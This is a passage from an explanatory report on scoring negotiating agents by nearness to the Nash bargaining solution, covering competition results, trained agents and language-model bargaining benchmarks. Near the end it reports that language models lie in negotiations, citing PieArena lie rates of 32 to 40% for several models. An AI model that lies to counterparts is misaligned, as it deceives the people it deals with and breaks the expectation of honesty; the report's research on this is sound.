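Average distances give more weight to scenarios with wide utility ranges. In the company purchase, two deals can be at most 0.71 apart. In the car sale, another scenario from the same competition, each party's favourite deal was worth 1 to that party and 0 to the other, so those two deals were 1.41 apart. Nash optimality divides each distance by the diagonal, which reduces this imbalance among reached deals.

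Product ratios avoid the problem only if the evaluator calculates a ratio for each negotiation and then averages them. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) instead divides the average product its system achieved by the average of the largest possible products, and calls the result "Nash efficiency".

Suppose two agents reach (9, 4) in example 2, with a product of 36 out of 37.5, and split every issue evenly in example 1, with a product of 9 out of 16. The average of the two ratios is 0.76. Dividing the averages instead gives 45/53.5, or 0.84, because example 2 has larger products and so counts for more. If we multiply both parties' utilities in example 1 by 10, its products become 100 times larger and the second score falls to 0.57, while the average of the ratios stays at 0.76.

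### Ties and near-ties

In example 1 with indivisible issues, (3, 5) and (5, 3) are both Nash points. A program that stored only the first would report a distance of 2.83 for the second. NegMAS avoids this by measuring the distance to the nearest Nash point. The product ratio needs no special rule, since tied deals have the same product.

When two deals have nearly equal Nash products, a small change in a reservation value can greatly change a deal's distance from the Nash solution. If the parties in example 2 can split issues only in half, the two best deals are (9, 4) and (4.5, 7). The Nash solution is (9, 4) if B's reservation value is 0.9, but (4.5, 7) if it is 1.1. With this change, the distance between (9, 4) and the Nash solution rises from 0 to 5.41, while the product ratio of (9, 4) falls only from 1 to 0.98. The ratio is therefore a much safer measure when an evaluator is unsure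 of a reservation value.

### Giving one agent credit for a joint result

Each deal results from the choices of both agents. NegMAS records the negotiation's Nash optimality for both of them, then averages the recorded values for each strategy. If a Hardliner in A's position gets (10, 0) from an agent that concedes everything, both agents receive a score of 0.60.

This can give very different agents almost the same average. In Renting and colleagues' tournament, the winning agent had an average distance to Nash of 0.407, and an agent whose opponents got 0.957 on average had a distance of 0.415. Results also depend on the choice of opponents. *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* reports that DoNA, which came second in the 2014 competition, did worse than every other agent in a later experiment with fewer opponents and more varied scenarios. Agents' scores are comparable only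 if they face the same opponents in the same scenarios, preferably on both sides of each negotiation.

An agent can also score well without being designed to be fair. In *Investigation of the fairness metrics in automated negotiations*, Rubio Bizcaino (2022) ran 20 tournaments with five agents that ignored fairness and two designed to be fair. The scenario had seven issues and ten million possible deals. The fair agent that matched its opponent's concessions had the lowest average distance to Nash, at 0.129. An agent that made random offers came second, at 0.131, ahead of the other fair agent. The random agent usually proposed only deals that gave it a utility above 0.6, and Rubio Bizcaino suggests that this filter kept its offers fairly close to the frontier.

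Rubio Bizcaino considers combining distance with the time taken to agree, because the random agent settled after an average of 29 rounds and the concession-matching agent after 187. Rubio Bizcaino calls this rule too simple, and it would also penalise a fair agent that found a good deal quickly.

### What other measures add

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports the agreement rate, each party's utility, the sum of the two utilities, and the distances to the Nash solution and the Pareto frontier. These measures overlap less than they might seem to.

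The rate of agreement shows whether a poor average comes from bad deals or no deals. An agent's own utility shows what it achieved for the person it represents, which a Nash score does not. For example, the agent for A gets 9 at (9, 4) but 6 at (6, 6). By default, NegMAS ranks agents by their average "advantage", which is their gain over the reservation value as a fraction of the largest gain on offer. Winning such a tournament is therefore evidence of bargaining success, and anyone assessing fairness needs the other columns of the results.

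The distance to the frontier shows how much of a poor score comes from value that neither party received. At (7.5, 3.3) it is 1.41, which accounts for most of that deal's distance to Nash. This distance also depends on the units of utility. *From Chats to Markets* shows why efficiency and fairness need separate measures. Claude reached deals close to the frontier in 21.2% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%, but the shares that were also fair by the product test were nearly equal, at 8.5% and 8.1%.

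In *self-play*, an agent negotiates with a copy of itself. There is no need to divide credit for the deal, because the same strategy produced both sides. But self-play can't show how the agent negotiates with other agents or how easily they exploit it. An agent that always reaches the Nash point with its copy might still concede everything to a Hardliner. NegMAS includes self-play by default, and one of its settings records only the self-play negotiations that fail. An agent that reached the Nash point in nine negotiations with its copy and failed in the tenth would have an average product ratio of 0.9 on the full record and 0 with that setting.

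## Results for programmed and trained negotiators

Designers usually build a negotiating agent to earn as much as possible for one side. Much of the evidence on whether such agents still end up near the Nash point comes from the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition.

### The competition from 2010 to 2014

Seven teams entered the first competition in 2010, which Agent K won. Eighteen teams entered in 2011, when the organisers ranked agents only by average utility. Baarslag et al. report the 2011 final, in which eight agents negotiated with one another in eight scenarios. The winner, HardHeaded, averaged a utility of 0.749. It lowered its demands on a fixed schedule, slowly at first, and used a model of its opponent only to choose among deals about equally good for itself.

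One finalist, Nice Tit-for-Tat, aimed for the Nash point. It answered each concession with one of its own, and when an opponent made a worse offer, it treated the offer as a mistake and waited for a better one. It averaged 0.678 and came seventh, statistically tied with the agents in fourth to sixth place.

Baarslag et al. also measured how far each finalist conceded, on a scale from 0 for an agent that only asks for its favourite deal to 1 for an agent that offers its opponent's favourite. Against a Hardliner, which never concedes, HardHeaded averaged 0.62 and Nice Tit-for-Tat averaged 0.88. Nice Tit-for-Tat, which had the fairer target, was therefore easier to exploit than HardHeaded.

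Agents that aimed for the Nash point were sometimes aiming for an uneven deal. One scenario, Nice or Die, has only three outcomes, worth (1, 0.16), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.16, 1), and both parties get 0 if they fail to agree. Baarslag et al. describe the middle outcome as the fair one, but its Nash product is only 0.09, while the other two each have a product of 0.16. The two uneven deals therefore tie as the Nash solution. Agents that alternated between them would average 0.58 each, nearly twice their payoff from the even deal.

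The 2014 competition used interacting issues and scenarios with up to 10⁵⁰ outcomes. AgentM won both of that year's rankings, one for an agent's own utility and one for the sum of the two utilities. *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* gives these averages for the top five agents over 21,600 further negotiations:

| Agent | Own utility | Distance to Nash | Distance to the frontier |
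|---|---|---|---|
| Gangster | 0.543 | 0.180 | 0.117 |
| AgentM | 0.511 | 0.163 | 0.112 |
| WhaleAgent | 0.490 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| E2Agent | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.180 |
| DoNA | 0.353 | 0.434 | 0.349 |

The agents that earned more also tended to finish nearer to the Nash outcome. This may be because the weaker agents lost a lot of value that neither party received (last column), which reduces an agent's own utility as well as its Nash score. The top three agents lost about the same amount, and the link is weaker among them. Gangster earned the most, but AgentM came closest to the Nash outcome. The order also depended on the scenarios. In those with 50 issues, WhaleAgent came closest, at 0.159.

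Rubio Bizcaino's comparison of fairness metrics at TU Delft deserves less weight than these results. It was a student project that tested seven agents in one scenario. An agent making random offers came within 0.002 of the best fair agent, and a gap that small could easily reverse in another scenario.

### A separate prize for fairness in 2024

In 2024 the competition's main league added a prize for the agent that came nearest to the Nash point on average. According to the ANL rulebook, the prize was meant to emphasise the cooperative side of the challenge. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2025), in *[COMP24] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results*, report that 21 teams entered. Their agents negotiated in randomly generated scenarios, with deadlines of 10 to 10,000 rounds. Utilities did not shrink over time, so most agents held out until the last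 moment.

ANAC (2024) published the ten finalists' scores for advantage, which measures an agent's own success, and for Nash optimality:

| Agent | Advantage | Nash optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Shochan | 0.405 | 0.885 |
| UOAgent | 0.404 | 0.867 |
| AgentRenting2024 | 0.394 | 0.865 |
| AntiAgent | 0.385 | 0.878 |
| HardChaosNegotiator | 0.348 | 0.854 |
| KosAgent | 0.337 | 0.865 |
| Nayesian2 | 0.333 | 0.878 |
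| CARCAgent | 0.313 | 0.881 |
| BidBot | 0.269 | 0.856 |
| AgentNyan | 0.254 | 0.828 |

Shochan won both prizes, so an agent can lead on both its own utility and nearness to the Nash point. Below first place, the two rankings are loosely related. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.47, where 1 would mean they put the agents in the same order and around 0 would mean the orders were unrelated. CARCAgent came second on Nash optimality but eighth on advantage. UOAgent almost matched Shochan's advantage but came fifth on Nash optimality.

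Nash optimality also varies much less between agents than advantage does. Shochan's advantage was about 60% higher than AgentNyan's, but its Nash optimality was only 7% higher. One likely reason is that both agents in a negotiation share a single Nash score.

Aydoğan and colleagues highlight that Shochan took the type of scenario into account. Where concessions would raise the opponent's utility more than they would lower Shochan's, it conceded gradually instead of waiting for the deadline. Such concessions make a deal more likely and often raise the Nash product, so this strategy could have helped Shochan win both prizes.

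The organisers then planned to move the league to a different problem, in which an agent negotiates with several opponents in sequence and its reward depends on the combination of deals it makes. A separate Nash point for each negotiation would be a poor benchmark there, because the value of one deal depends on the others. ANAC (2025) has released the agents that teams submitted in 2025, so other researchers can run them in two-party scenarios where the Nash point is well defined.

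### MiCRO and the smallest possible concession

Many competition agents try to predict what their opponents want. MiCRO, a strategy that Dave de Jonge introduced in 2022, does without any such model. Its name stands for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers". *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* describes the two-party version as follows:

1. Before the talks, the agent lists every possible deal from best to worst for itself.
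2. If its opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has, the agent proposes the next deal on its list. Otherwise it repeats an old offer.
3. It accepts an offer that is at least as good for it as the lowest offer it is currently willing to make.
4. It never proposes or accepts a deal worth less than its reservation value.

Suppose two MiCRO agents negotiate example 2, with each issue divisible only into halves:

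| Round | A proposes | B replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| 2 | (9.5, 2) | (0.5, 8) |
| 3 | (9, 4) | (4.5, 7) |
| 4 | (5.5, 3) | (1, 6) |
| 5 | (5, 5) | accepts |

A proposes the Nash solution, (9, 4), in round 3. B refuses because the next deal on its own list would give it 7. The agents eventually agree on the even split, whose product of 25 is 69% of the maximum. Like the compromise rules based on rankings, MiCRO ignores how much better one deal is than the next.

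MiCRO has nevertheless done well on utility. It came ninth of 19 in the 2022 competition and second of 15 in 2023. A later analysis of the 2022 entrants found that it formed the best equilibrium among them, meaning that when everyone uses MiCRO, no one gains by switching to another submitted strategy.

With several opponents, MiCRO needs a new rule for when to concede. The 2025 version makes a new offer only if every opponent has made at least as many new offers as it has. If it conceded whenever any one opponent did, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while a third agent benefited without conceding. The 2025 version also counts accepting an offer as a concession, because otherwise three agents could repeat old proposals forever.

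*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* tests this version against the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions, in every possible group of three and in ten scenarios:

| Agent | Average utility | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko | 0.796 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 99.0% |

MiCRO's small lead over AgreeableAgent2018 could be due to chance. Two groups were in equilibrium, one of three MiCRO agents, which averaged 0.837 each, and one of three PonPoko agents, which averaged 0.746. De Jonge concluded from the two-party results that the competition's scenarios may be too simple to reward sophisticated opponent models. The three-party test did not measure distance to the Nash solution, and the example above shows why that distance cannot be inferred from a high average utility.

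### Learning to negotiate in example 1

Chang trained neural networks on example 1, where the Nash point is (4, 4). One network decided whether to accept an offer, and another made counteroffers. They learned by trial and error over thousands of practice negotiations, each limited to 20 rounds. The reward was the agent's own utility from a deal, or −1 if talks failed, so nothing in the training rewarded fairness.

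In one experiment, the final offers came from the opponent, so what mattered was when the trained agent accepted. The opponent demanded a utility of 6 at the start and lowered its demand steadily towards 0. Each round of delay reduced the value of a deal by 6%. Chang compared two ways for the opponent to construct its offers. It could give up the issues it valued least first, which keeps every offer on the frontier, or it could pick at random among all the deals that met its current demand. These are the averages over 400 games:

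| Opponent's offers | Distance to Nash | Distance to the frontier | Trained agent's discounted utility | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least valued issue first | 0.46 | 0.00 | 2.61 | 5.7 |
| Random deal that meets the demand | 1.64 | 0.54 | 1.84 | 4.9 |

Deals picked completely at random, without regard to any demand, were 1.92 from the Nash point.

It would be a mistake to credit the trained agent with the low distance of 0.46. After 5.7 of the 20 rounds, the opponent still demands about 4.3. The efficient deal at that level is (3.7, 4.3), which is about 0.4 from the Nash point. The trained agent happened to accept at about that time because delay was costly. Waiting until round 9.5 would have been slightly better for it, with a discounted utility of 2.69, but the deal would have been about (4.85, 3.15), at a distance of 1.2. **A more skilful agent would have finished farther from the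 Nash point.**

In a second experiment, the trained agent made the offers, the opponent again conceded steadily, and there was no penalty for delay. The network output a centre and a spread for the agent's share of each issue, and the agent then drew its offer from a probability distribution. Chang tried the normal, beta and Cauchy distributions. The Cauchy has a sharper peak than the normal but produces extreme values more often.

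| Offers | Trained agent's utility | Distance to Nash | Distance to the frontier | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 5.05 | 2.26 | 0.22 | 14.7 |
| Normal | 4.99 | 1.59 | 0.08 | 11.0 |
| Beta | 3.59 | 1.74 | 1.00 | 10.1 |
| Random | not reported | 1.90 | 1.25 | not reported |

The policy that earned the most, Cauchy, was the farthest from the Nash point, farther even than random offers. It held out longer. A steadily conceding opponent accepts a deal worth about 2.7 to itself in round 11, but 1.6 by round 14.7. Holding out earned the trained agent only 0.06 more than the normal policy.

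The normal policy's deals clustered around (5, 3), where the trained agent gets all of issues 2 and 3. That deal is 1.41 from the Nash point, as far as the wasteful deal at (3, 3), which splits every issue evenly. Only the small distance to the frontier shows that the normal policy took advantage of its opponent instead of wasting value.

Chang also had the two networks negotiate with each other. At first the accepting network accepted whatever it was offered. After about 1,600 rounds of training, it began to let some talks fail, and the offering network responded with fairer offers. Chang calls this a non-credible threat, the kind that Rubinstein's model excludes. It worked here because the offering network learned from talks that had actually failed.

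The last opponents answered concessions with concessions. A simple tit-for-tat opponent ignored the trained agent's preferences, and the talks again moved towards (5, 3). A Bayesian tit-for-tat opponent estimated those preferences and, at each level of its own demand, looked for the deal the trained agent would like best. Against this opponent, the trained agent learned to settle near (4, 4) within four moves. Chang plots these deals but gives no average distance. The trained agent had the same design and selfish reward in both cases, so the opponent seems to account for the fairer result.

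All these results come from one pair of mirror-image preferences, which Chang acknowledges as a weakness. Example 1 can show that an agent exploits a weak opponent, because (5, 3) is a different deal from (4, 4), but not whether agents settling at (4, 4) favour the Nash solution over other fairness standards that pick the same deal. A lopsided scenario such as example 2 would be more informative.

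### Deal or No Deal with people

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) tested agents from Google DeepMind against people. In the game, Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven items, which are books, hats and basketballs. Together the items are worth 10 points to each player, but the players value each item differently and cannot see each other's values. They have ten turns in total, and both get 0 if they fail to agree.

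Four of the five agents used a neural network to estimate the opponent's values, then simulated many possible continuations before choosing a move. These agents had trained against a growing population of earlier agents. Two of them, Fair and Coop, scored each simulated ending by the Nash product, which is the product of the players' points. Comp2 counted only its own points, and Comp1 also considered inequality. The fifth agent, IndRL, learned by playing against itself and did not simulate.

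The researchers picked these five from more than 100 candidates. They chose Fair because its points differed least from its opponents' in games between agents, and Coop because its games produced high joint results. Each of 129 people then played the agents for 10 cents a point, for a total of 547 games:

| Agent | People's average | Agent's average | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 44.2 |
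| Coop | 6.71 | 6.17 | 41.4 |
| IndRL | 5.86 | 6.50 | 38.1 |
| Comp2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 33.1 |
| Comp1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 28.1 |

In a separate set of 483 games between people, players averaged 6.93, which corresponds to a product of 48.0. The two agents that pursued the Nash product came closest to this figure.

Yet Fair also had the largest gap between the two averages, with people getting 1.41 points more than the agent, even though it had been even-handed with other agents. Fair's owner might have preferred IndRL, which scored half a point more on average, although the margins of error overlap.

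The Nash product in the table is essentially one average multiplied by the other. Li and colleagues did not compare each deal with the best product available in that game, and lopsided deals in opposite directions can cancel out in the averages. The 44.2 therefore shows that both sides did well overall, but not how many deals were near the Nash point for their game. The results also exclude games that ran past a two-minute limit. These were about 15% of the games with agents and 6% of those between people, so the comparison may make the agents look better than they were.

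Games between agents poorly predicted the results of games with people. IndRL's product rose from 23.5 against its own copy to 38.1 against people, while Coop's fell from 44.5 to 41.4. Li and colleagues suggest that Coop's may have fallen because it had adapted too closely to the behavior of other agents.

### Estimating the Nash point from offers

An agent that aims for the Nash point needs to know its opponent's preferences, and when these are private, it can only infer them from offers. HardHeaded counted how often its opponent asked for each option on an issue, assuming that parties ask most often for what they value most. Nice Tit-for-Tat used a Bayesian model, which starts from many possible sets of preferences and shifts weight to those that best explain the offers so far. DeepMind's network learned to predict hidden values from practice games in which the true values were recorded.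 In the 2024 league, only the reservation value was hidden, and entrants estimated it using methods including curve fitting, Bayesian learning and neural networks.

Chang's Bayesian tit-for-tat opponent used a simple rule to estimate the other negotiator's weights. It rescaled the shares in each demand to add up to 1, averaged each issue's share over all demands, and multiplied the averages by 6, the sum of the weights. Suppose B uses this rule in example 1, and A first demands everything, then everything except issue 1. The rescaled demands are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), so B estimates A's weights as 1, 2.5 and 2.5, while the true weights are 1, 2 and 3.

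With this modest error in the estimated weights, the product is largest when A gets all of issue 3 and three-quarters of issue 2, instead of half. B would therefore aim for a deal that actually gives the parties (4.5, 3.5), which is half a unit less for B than the true Nash point.

Further offers can reduce the error. If A next gives up half of issue 2, B's estimate becomes about 0.67, 2.33 and 3, and its target moves to about (4.2, 3.8). But the estimate improves only because A concedes first on the issue it values least. If A always reduced its demands on all three issues equally, B would estimate that they were equally important to A and would aim for (4.5, 3.5) however many offers it received.

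### Misreporting preferences to a mediator

A party can also create such errors on purpose. Suppose that in example 1 the parties report their weights to a mediator, which selects the Nash solution for those reports. If B reports honestly and A reports 1, 2.5 and 2.5, A gets 4.5 instead of 4.

A gains even more from a bigger lie. If A reports 0, 4 and 2, the mediator gives it all of issues 2 and 3, so A's true payoff is 5 and B's is 3. A would have received issue 3 anyway. Because A understates how much it values issue 3 and overstates how much it values issue 2, the mediator calculates that A needs more of issue 2.

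A cannot gain more than 5 by lying if B is honest. The Nash solution gives each party at least half of its largest possible gain, so B gets at least 3, and A can then get at most 5. An evaluator who knew the true weights would still give the deal in which A gets 5 and B gets 3 a product ratio of 0.94.

In 1979, Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed that when parties divide a single divisible good and can claim to be risk-averse or risk-neutral, each does best to claim to be risk-neutral, whatever the other reports. In the earlier division of 100 dollars, the risk-averse party gets 33.33 dollars if it reports honestly and 50 if it claims to be risk-neutral. If both parties claim to be risk-neutral, the mediator splits the money evenly, whatever their real attitudes to risk.

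Joel Sobel extended the analysis to several goods in 1981 and found that strategic reports can still lead to a fair division. In equilibrium, the reporting game can produce the same division as a market in which everyone has an equal budget and trades on their true preferences.

In example 1, such an equilibrium has both parties report weights of 3, 2 and 3, which add up to 8 and are proportional to the market prices of the issues. The Nash solution guarantees B half of its reported total, so whatever A reports, it can't get issues worth more than 4 at those weights. Within that limit, A does best by taking all of issue 3 and half of issue 2, which is worth 4 to A at its true weights. The same reasoning applies to B, so neither can gain by changing its report. They end up at the true Nash point even though both reports are false.

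This equilibrium requires a mediator that breaks ties in the right way, because when the reports are identical, every division worth 4 to each side has the same product. The parties also need to know each other's true weights to work out what to report, and with that knowledge they could have found the Nash deal without a mediator.

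## Language-model negotiators and the choice of reference point

Language models negotiate in ordinary words, often for people who have never put numbers on what they want. Computing the Nash solution requires such numbers, so researchers write a scenario and decide what every settlement is worth to each side. They give each model its own side's values in the prompt and compute the benchmark from both sets.

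### Score sheets behind the conversation

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical design. Five parties, including a company, a ministry and local communities, negotiate over five issues in a project, such as its budget and location. Each issue has four options, so 1,024 deals are possible. Each model's prompt contains its party's private score for every option and a threshold, which is what the party gets if the talks fail. A party's utility from a deal is the sum of its scores for the options in that deal. The only information a model gets about the other parties' interests is a description in prose.

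The models argue in free text, but each proposal must choose one option for every issue, and the other parties then vote on it. A program can therefore look up what any proposal is worth to each party, and could find the largest Nash product by checking all 1,024 deals. Sarker and colleagues focus on agreement rates because they want to know whether models learn to distrust a participant that secretly wants the talks to fail. Their voting rule also fits the Nash solution badly, because a deal passes with four of the five votes and can leave one party worse off than no deal. The Nash solution considers only deals that leave no party worse off than no deal.

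The private thresholds are useful even without a Nash score, because agreement rate alone can make a worse negotiator look better. GPT-5.4 Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of games without its reasoning mode and in 95.5% with it. But a party accepted less than its own threshold in 67.8% of the agreements without reasoning, compared with 14.7% of those with reasoning.

### What a description leaves out

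An assistant that bargains for a real person may know only which issues matter more to that person. Suppose that in example 2, B is told only that issue 1 matters more than issue 2. With B's true weights, 6 and 4, the Nash solution lets A keep five-sixths of issue 1. A would keep five-eighths if the weights were 8 and 2, and ten-elevenths if they were 5.5 and 4.5. All three pairs of weights fit what B was told.

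An evaluator can still spot a wasteful deal from a good description of the parties' preferences. For example, if A cares about almost nothing but issue 1 and B clearly values both issues, A should give up issue 2 before it gives up any of issue 1. But to tell which efficient deal is the Nash solution, the evaluator also needs the sizes of the weights and the reservation values.

Free conversation can also make it unclear what the parties agreed to. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Dirk Bergemann and colleagues point out that a price in a message might be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Their models make binding offers through a separate command and use messages only to persuade.

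Wael Albayaydh and Rui Zhao ran into this problem in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, which tests two models. Errors in detecting agreements at first made free dialogue look much less successful than it was. After an audit, the models' success rates in free dialogue were about 97% and 93.3%, against 100% for both with structured offers. With 30 trials per condition, that difference is one or two failed negotiations per model. Albayaydh and Zhao compare deals with the largest possible sum of utilities. By that standard, every deal in example 1 from (5, 3) to (3, 5) is perfect.

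Records of human bargaining do not fill the gap; *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* notes that people fix on opening offers and often accept an early deal instead of looking for a better one. On CaSiNo, a collection of human dialogues about dividing camping supplies, widely used generative models achieved almost none of the available joint gain.

### Items, treaties and job offers

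In the 2025 workshop paper *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had agents divide a set of items that each side valued differently. They compared nine language-model variants with hand-written strategies and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Their analysis treats the choice of agent as a *meta-game*, in which each person picks an agent to send and the payoffs are the average results when those agents meet. An agent's *regret* is how much a person loses in equilibrium by sending it instead of the best available one. Measuring regret in equilibrium partly solves the problem that an agent's average result depends on which opponents it faces, because the equilibrium gives more weight to opponents that people would have reason to send.

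OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models.

The fairness standard here is *envy-freeness*, a much looser test than nearness to the Nash solution. In example 2, a party feels no envy if it gets at least 5, half the total value it places on the items. Every deal on the frontier from (7.5, 5) to (5, 6.67) passes, and the Nash point is at one end of that range. The even split at (5, 5) also passes, although both parties could do better.

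Zhang, Chen and colleagues use the Nash solution in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. They ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which agents allocated items, bargained over treaties or decided together which projects to fund. A Princeton thesis of the same title (2026) describes an index of exploitation that compares the outcomes of the item and treaty games with the Nash solution. For the funding game, the index uses *Lindahl cost sharing*, a standard economists developed for goods that everyone shares, in which each party's contribution reflects how much it benefits from a project.

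Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) took the scenarios in *PieArena* from MBA negotiation courses. They started with 326 models, kept 13, and collected more than 25,000 transcripts of models negotiating with each other, plus 167 sessions with business students. They measured the *total pie* (the parties' joint gain over having no deal) and each party's share of it.

One case, a job offer with several terms, tested how much value two copies of the same model could create. The table gives the average total pie as a fraction of the largest possible for some of the models. The last column adds software that prompts a model to track the other side's preferences and plan each round:

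| Negotiators | Without added software | With added software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Business students | 0.874 | not applicable |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

With or without the software, GPT-5 did significantly better than the 23 pairs of students. Without it, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse than the students, but no model did significantly worse with it.

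If the parties can pass money to each other one for one, the total pie and the shares determine the product ratio. For a total pie T and a share s, the ratio is

4s(1 − s)T²

An even split of GPT-5's average pie of 0.960 has a ratio of 0.92. A 70% to 30% split lowers the ratio to 0.77, close to the 0.76 for an even split of the students' average pie. A lopsided division could therefore cancel nearly all of GPT-5's advantage in creating value, and the total pie alone would not show it.

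For games between different models, Zhu and colleagues rank the models by the difference in their shares, after adjusting for which model spoke first and which role each had. A high rank means that a model tends to take more than its opponents, which is evidence of bargaining strength, not fairness.

### A Nash product for commercial contracts

*From Chats to Markets* applies something close to a Nash score to models from early 2026. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. The agents negotiate a price and other terms, such as lease length or return policy. Every utility is measured in money, and a change in price moves money from one side to the other. So if the price can move freely, the Nash solution splits the largest possible total surplus equally.

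Up to 80 points of the main score are for quality, in proportion to four times the product of the two parties' shares of the largest possible surplus. In a two-party task, this quantity is the product ratio. Any valid deal earns another 20 points, and every extra round reduces the total by 1%. A first-round deal that gives one party nothing therefore scores 20 out of 100.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 42.3, followed by GPT-5.4 at 35.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 34.8. Two open models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, scored 25.1 and 22.9. Gemini's negotiations lasted 5.7 rounds on average. If they all ended in valid deals, its score corresponds to an average product ratio of only about 0.30.

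Gemini's deals captured 67% of the largest joint surplus on average. Splitting the captured surplus equally every time would have given an average ratio of at least 0.67², or 0.45, so uneven divisions or invalid deals must also have lowered the score. Most of the tasks involve several buyers or sellers, which made them harder. Gemini scored 40.6 in these tasks and 47.3 in two-party ones.

The agents in these tests write down an estimate of the other side's limit before each message. When the researchers removed that step, Qwen3-VL's score in two-party tasks fell from 30.9 to 27.4. Estimating an opponent's preferences seems to help a little, but the low scores suggest that it is not enough to negotiate well. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* makes the same point in its title.

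### Prices and hidden limits

In many tests of language models, the two sides negotiate only a price, and neither knows the other's limit. If both sides value money in proportion to its amount and get nothing without a deal, the Nash price is midway between the limits. A buyer who would pay up to 100 can't calculate this price, because it is 75 if the seller's limit is 50 and 90 if the seller's limit is 80. The buyer could ask for the seller's limit, but the seller would gain by overstating it.

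This limits what even perfect negotiators can achieve. In the earlier example with sealed prices, the buyer's and the seller's values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If they traded whenever the buyer valued the item more, their average joint gain would be 1/6. The best voluntary procedure achieves an average gain of 9/64, about 84% of that. An evaluator who knows both values and compares every negotiation with its Nash point would blame the agents for the missing 16%.

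The ceiling assumes that each agent pursues its own interest. Two agents that always told each other their true limits could split the difference every time. But an honest agent would do badly against a liar, and current models lie. PieArena reports lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though xAI's models lied much less.

Some researchers therefore measure how much of the available range an agent captures. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TERMS-Bench, in which 13 models each played the same 1,800 price negotiations against a simulated opponent. An agent's score is its gain divided by the distance between the two sides' limits. If the buyer's limit is 100, the seller's limit is 60 and they agree on 70, the buyer gains 30 out of a possible 40 and scores 0.75.

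The Nash price would give the buyer 0.5, so an agent can score above the Nash solution on this scale. This scale makes sense for a test of skill, because the opponent is a program and represents nobody. It would be misleading as a fairness score, because a score of 1 means that the other side gained nothing and the Nash product is 0.

The average score is the agreement rate multiplied by the average share in the deals reached. An agent that agrees 90% of the time and averages 60% of the range in its deals scores 0.54. The leading models almost always reached a deal when one was possible, so they differed mainly in their shares, how well they read their opponent, and how reliably they followed the rules.

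Because TERMS-Bench specifies exactly how the opponent behaves, a program can also calculate the best possible policy against it. TERMS-Bench also measures how a model's results change when it is given either the best possible estimate of the opponent's hidden traits or the traits themselves. A model that still falls short of the best policy when given the traits has trouble acting on information, not just inferring it, and its distance from the Nash point could not separate those two problems.

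Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful agent opened with an extreme price and then made measured concessions. It got the largest share of the surplus and had the highest rate of agreement. Agents that conceded quickly got less as buyers and closed fewer deals.

They then trained two smaller Qwen models. Imitating good negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them agree less often. Reinforcement learning brought the agreement rate back up but lost some of the extra surplus. The reward did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad deal, so the models learned to close deals.

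### Equilibrium as a benchmark

A different approach is to ask what rational agents would do with the same limited information. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba to run 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract that sets a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knows how strong demand is.

Their benchmark is a *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each party does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's offers by the rules of probability. Some delay is rational, as when a buyer turns down an early offer to show that demand is weak. Negotiations in this equilibrium take 1.25 rounds on average.

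The models averaged 2.98 rounds per negotiation. They agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and obtained 95.4% of the largest possible surplus before accounting for delay. They then lost between 21% and 34% of that surplus to delay, depending on how impatient the parties were, and a score that ignored time would not measure this loss.

The equilibrium is a standard for how competently a model bargains, not for whether the outcome is fair. It gives a patient party more than an impatient one, and the models' results also depended heavily on patience. The discount factors in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment deliberately produced. With the right instruction, a firm can raise its profit by having its agent act more patiently than the firm really is. An evaluator who treats the equilibrium for those prompts as fair would then approve of an advantage that one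 side gained by changing its prompt.

Under the Nash solution, the deal should change when a party's alternative changes. In example 2, it moves from (7.5, 5) to (6, 6) when B can get 2 elsewhere. *LLM Rationalis?*, a 2025 comparison of people with four language models, includes six scenarios with unequal power. The models settled on fixed targets near the extremes of the possible range, whatever their leverage, while people adapted. Such an agent could reach the Nash point in one scenario by luck and miss it in the next. Evaluators can test whether an agent responds to its circumstances by changing one reservation value and rerunning the negotiation.

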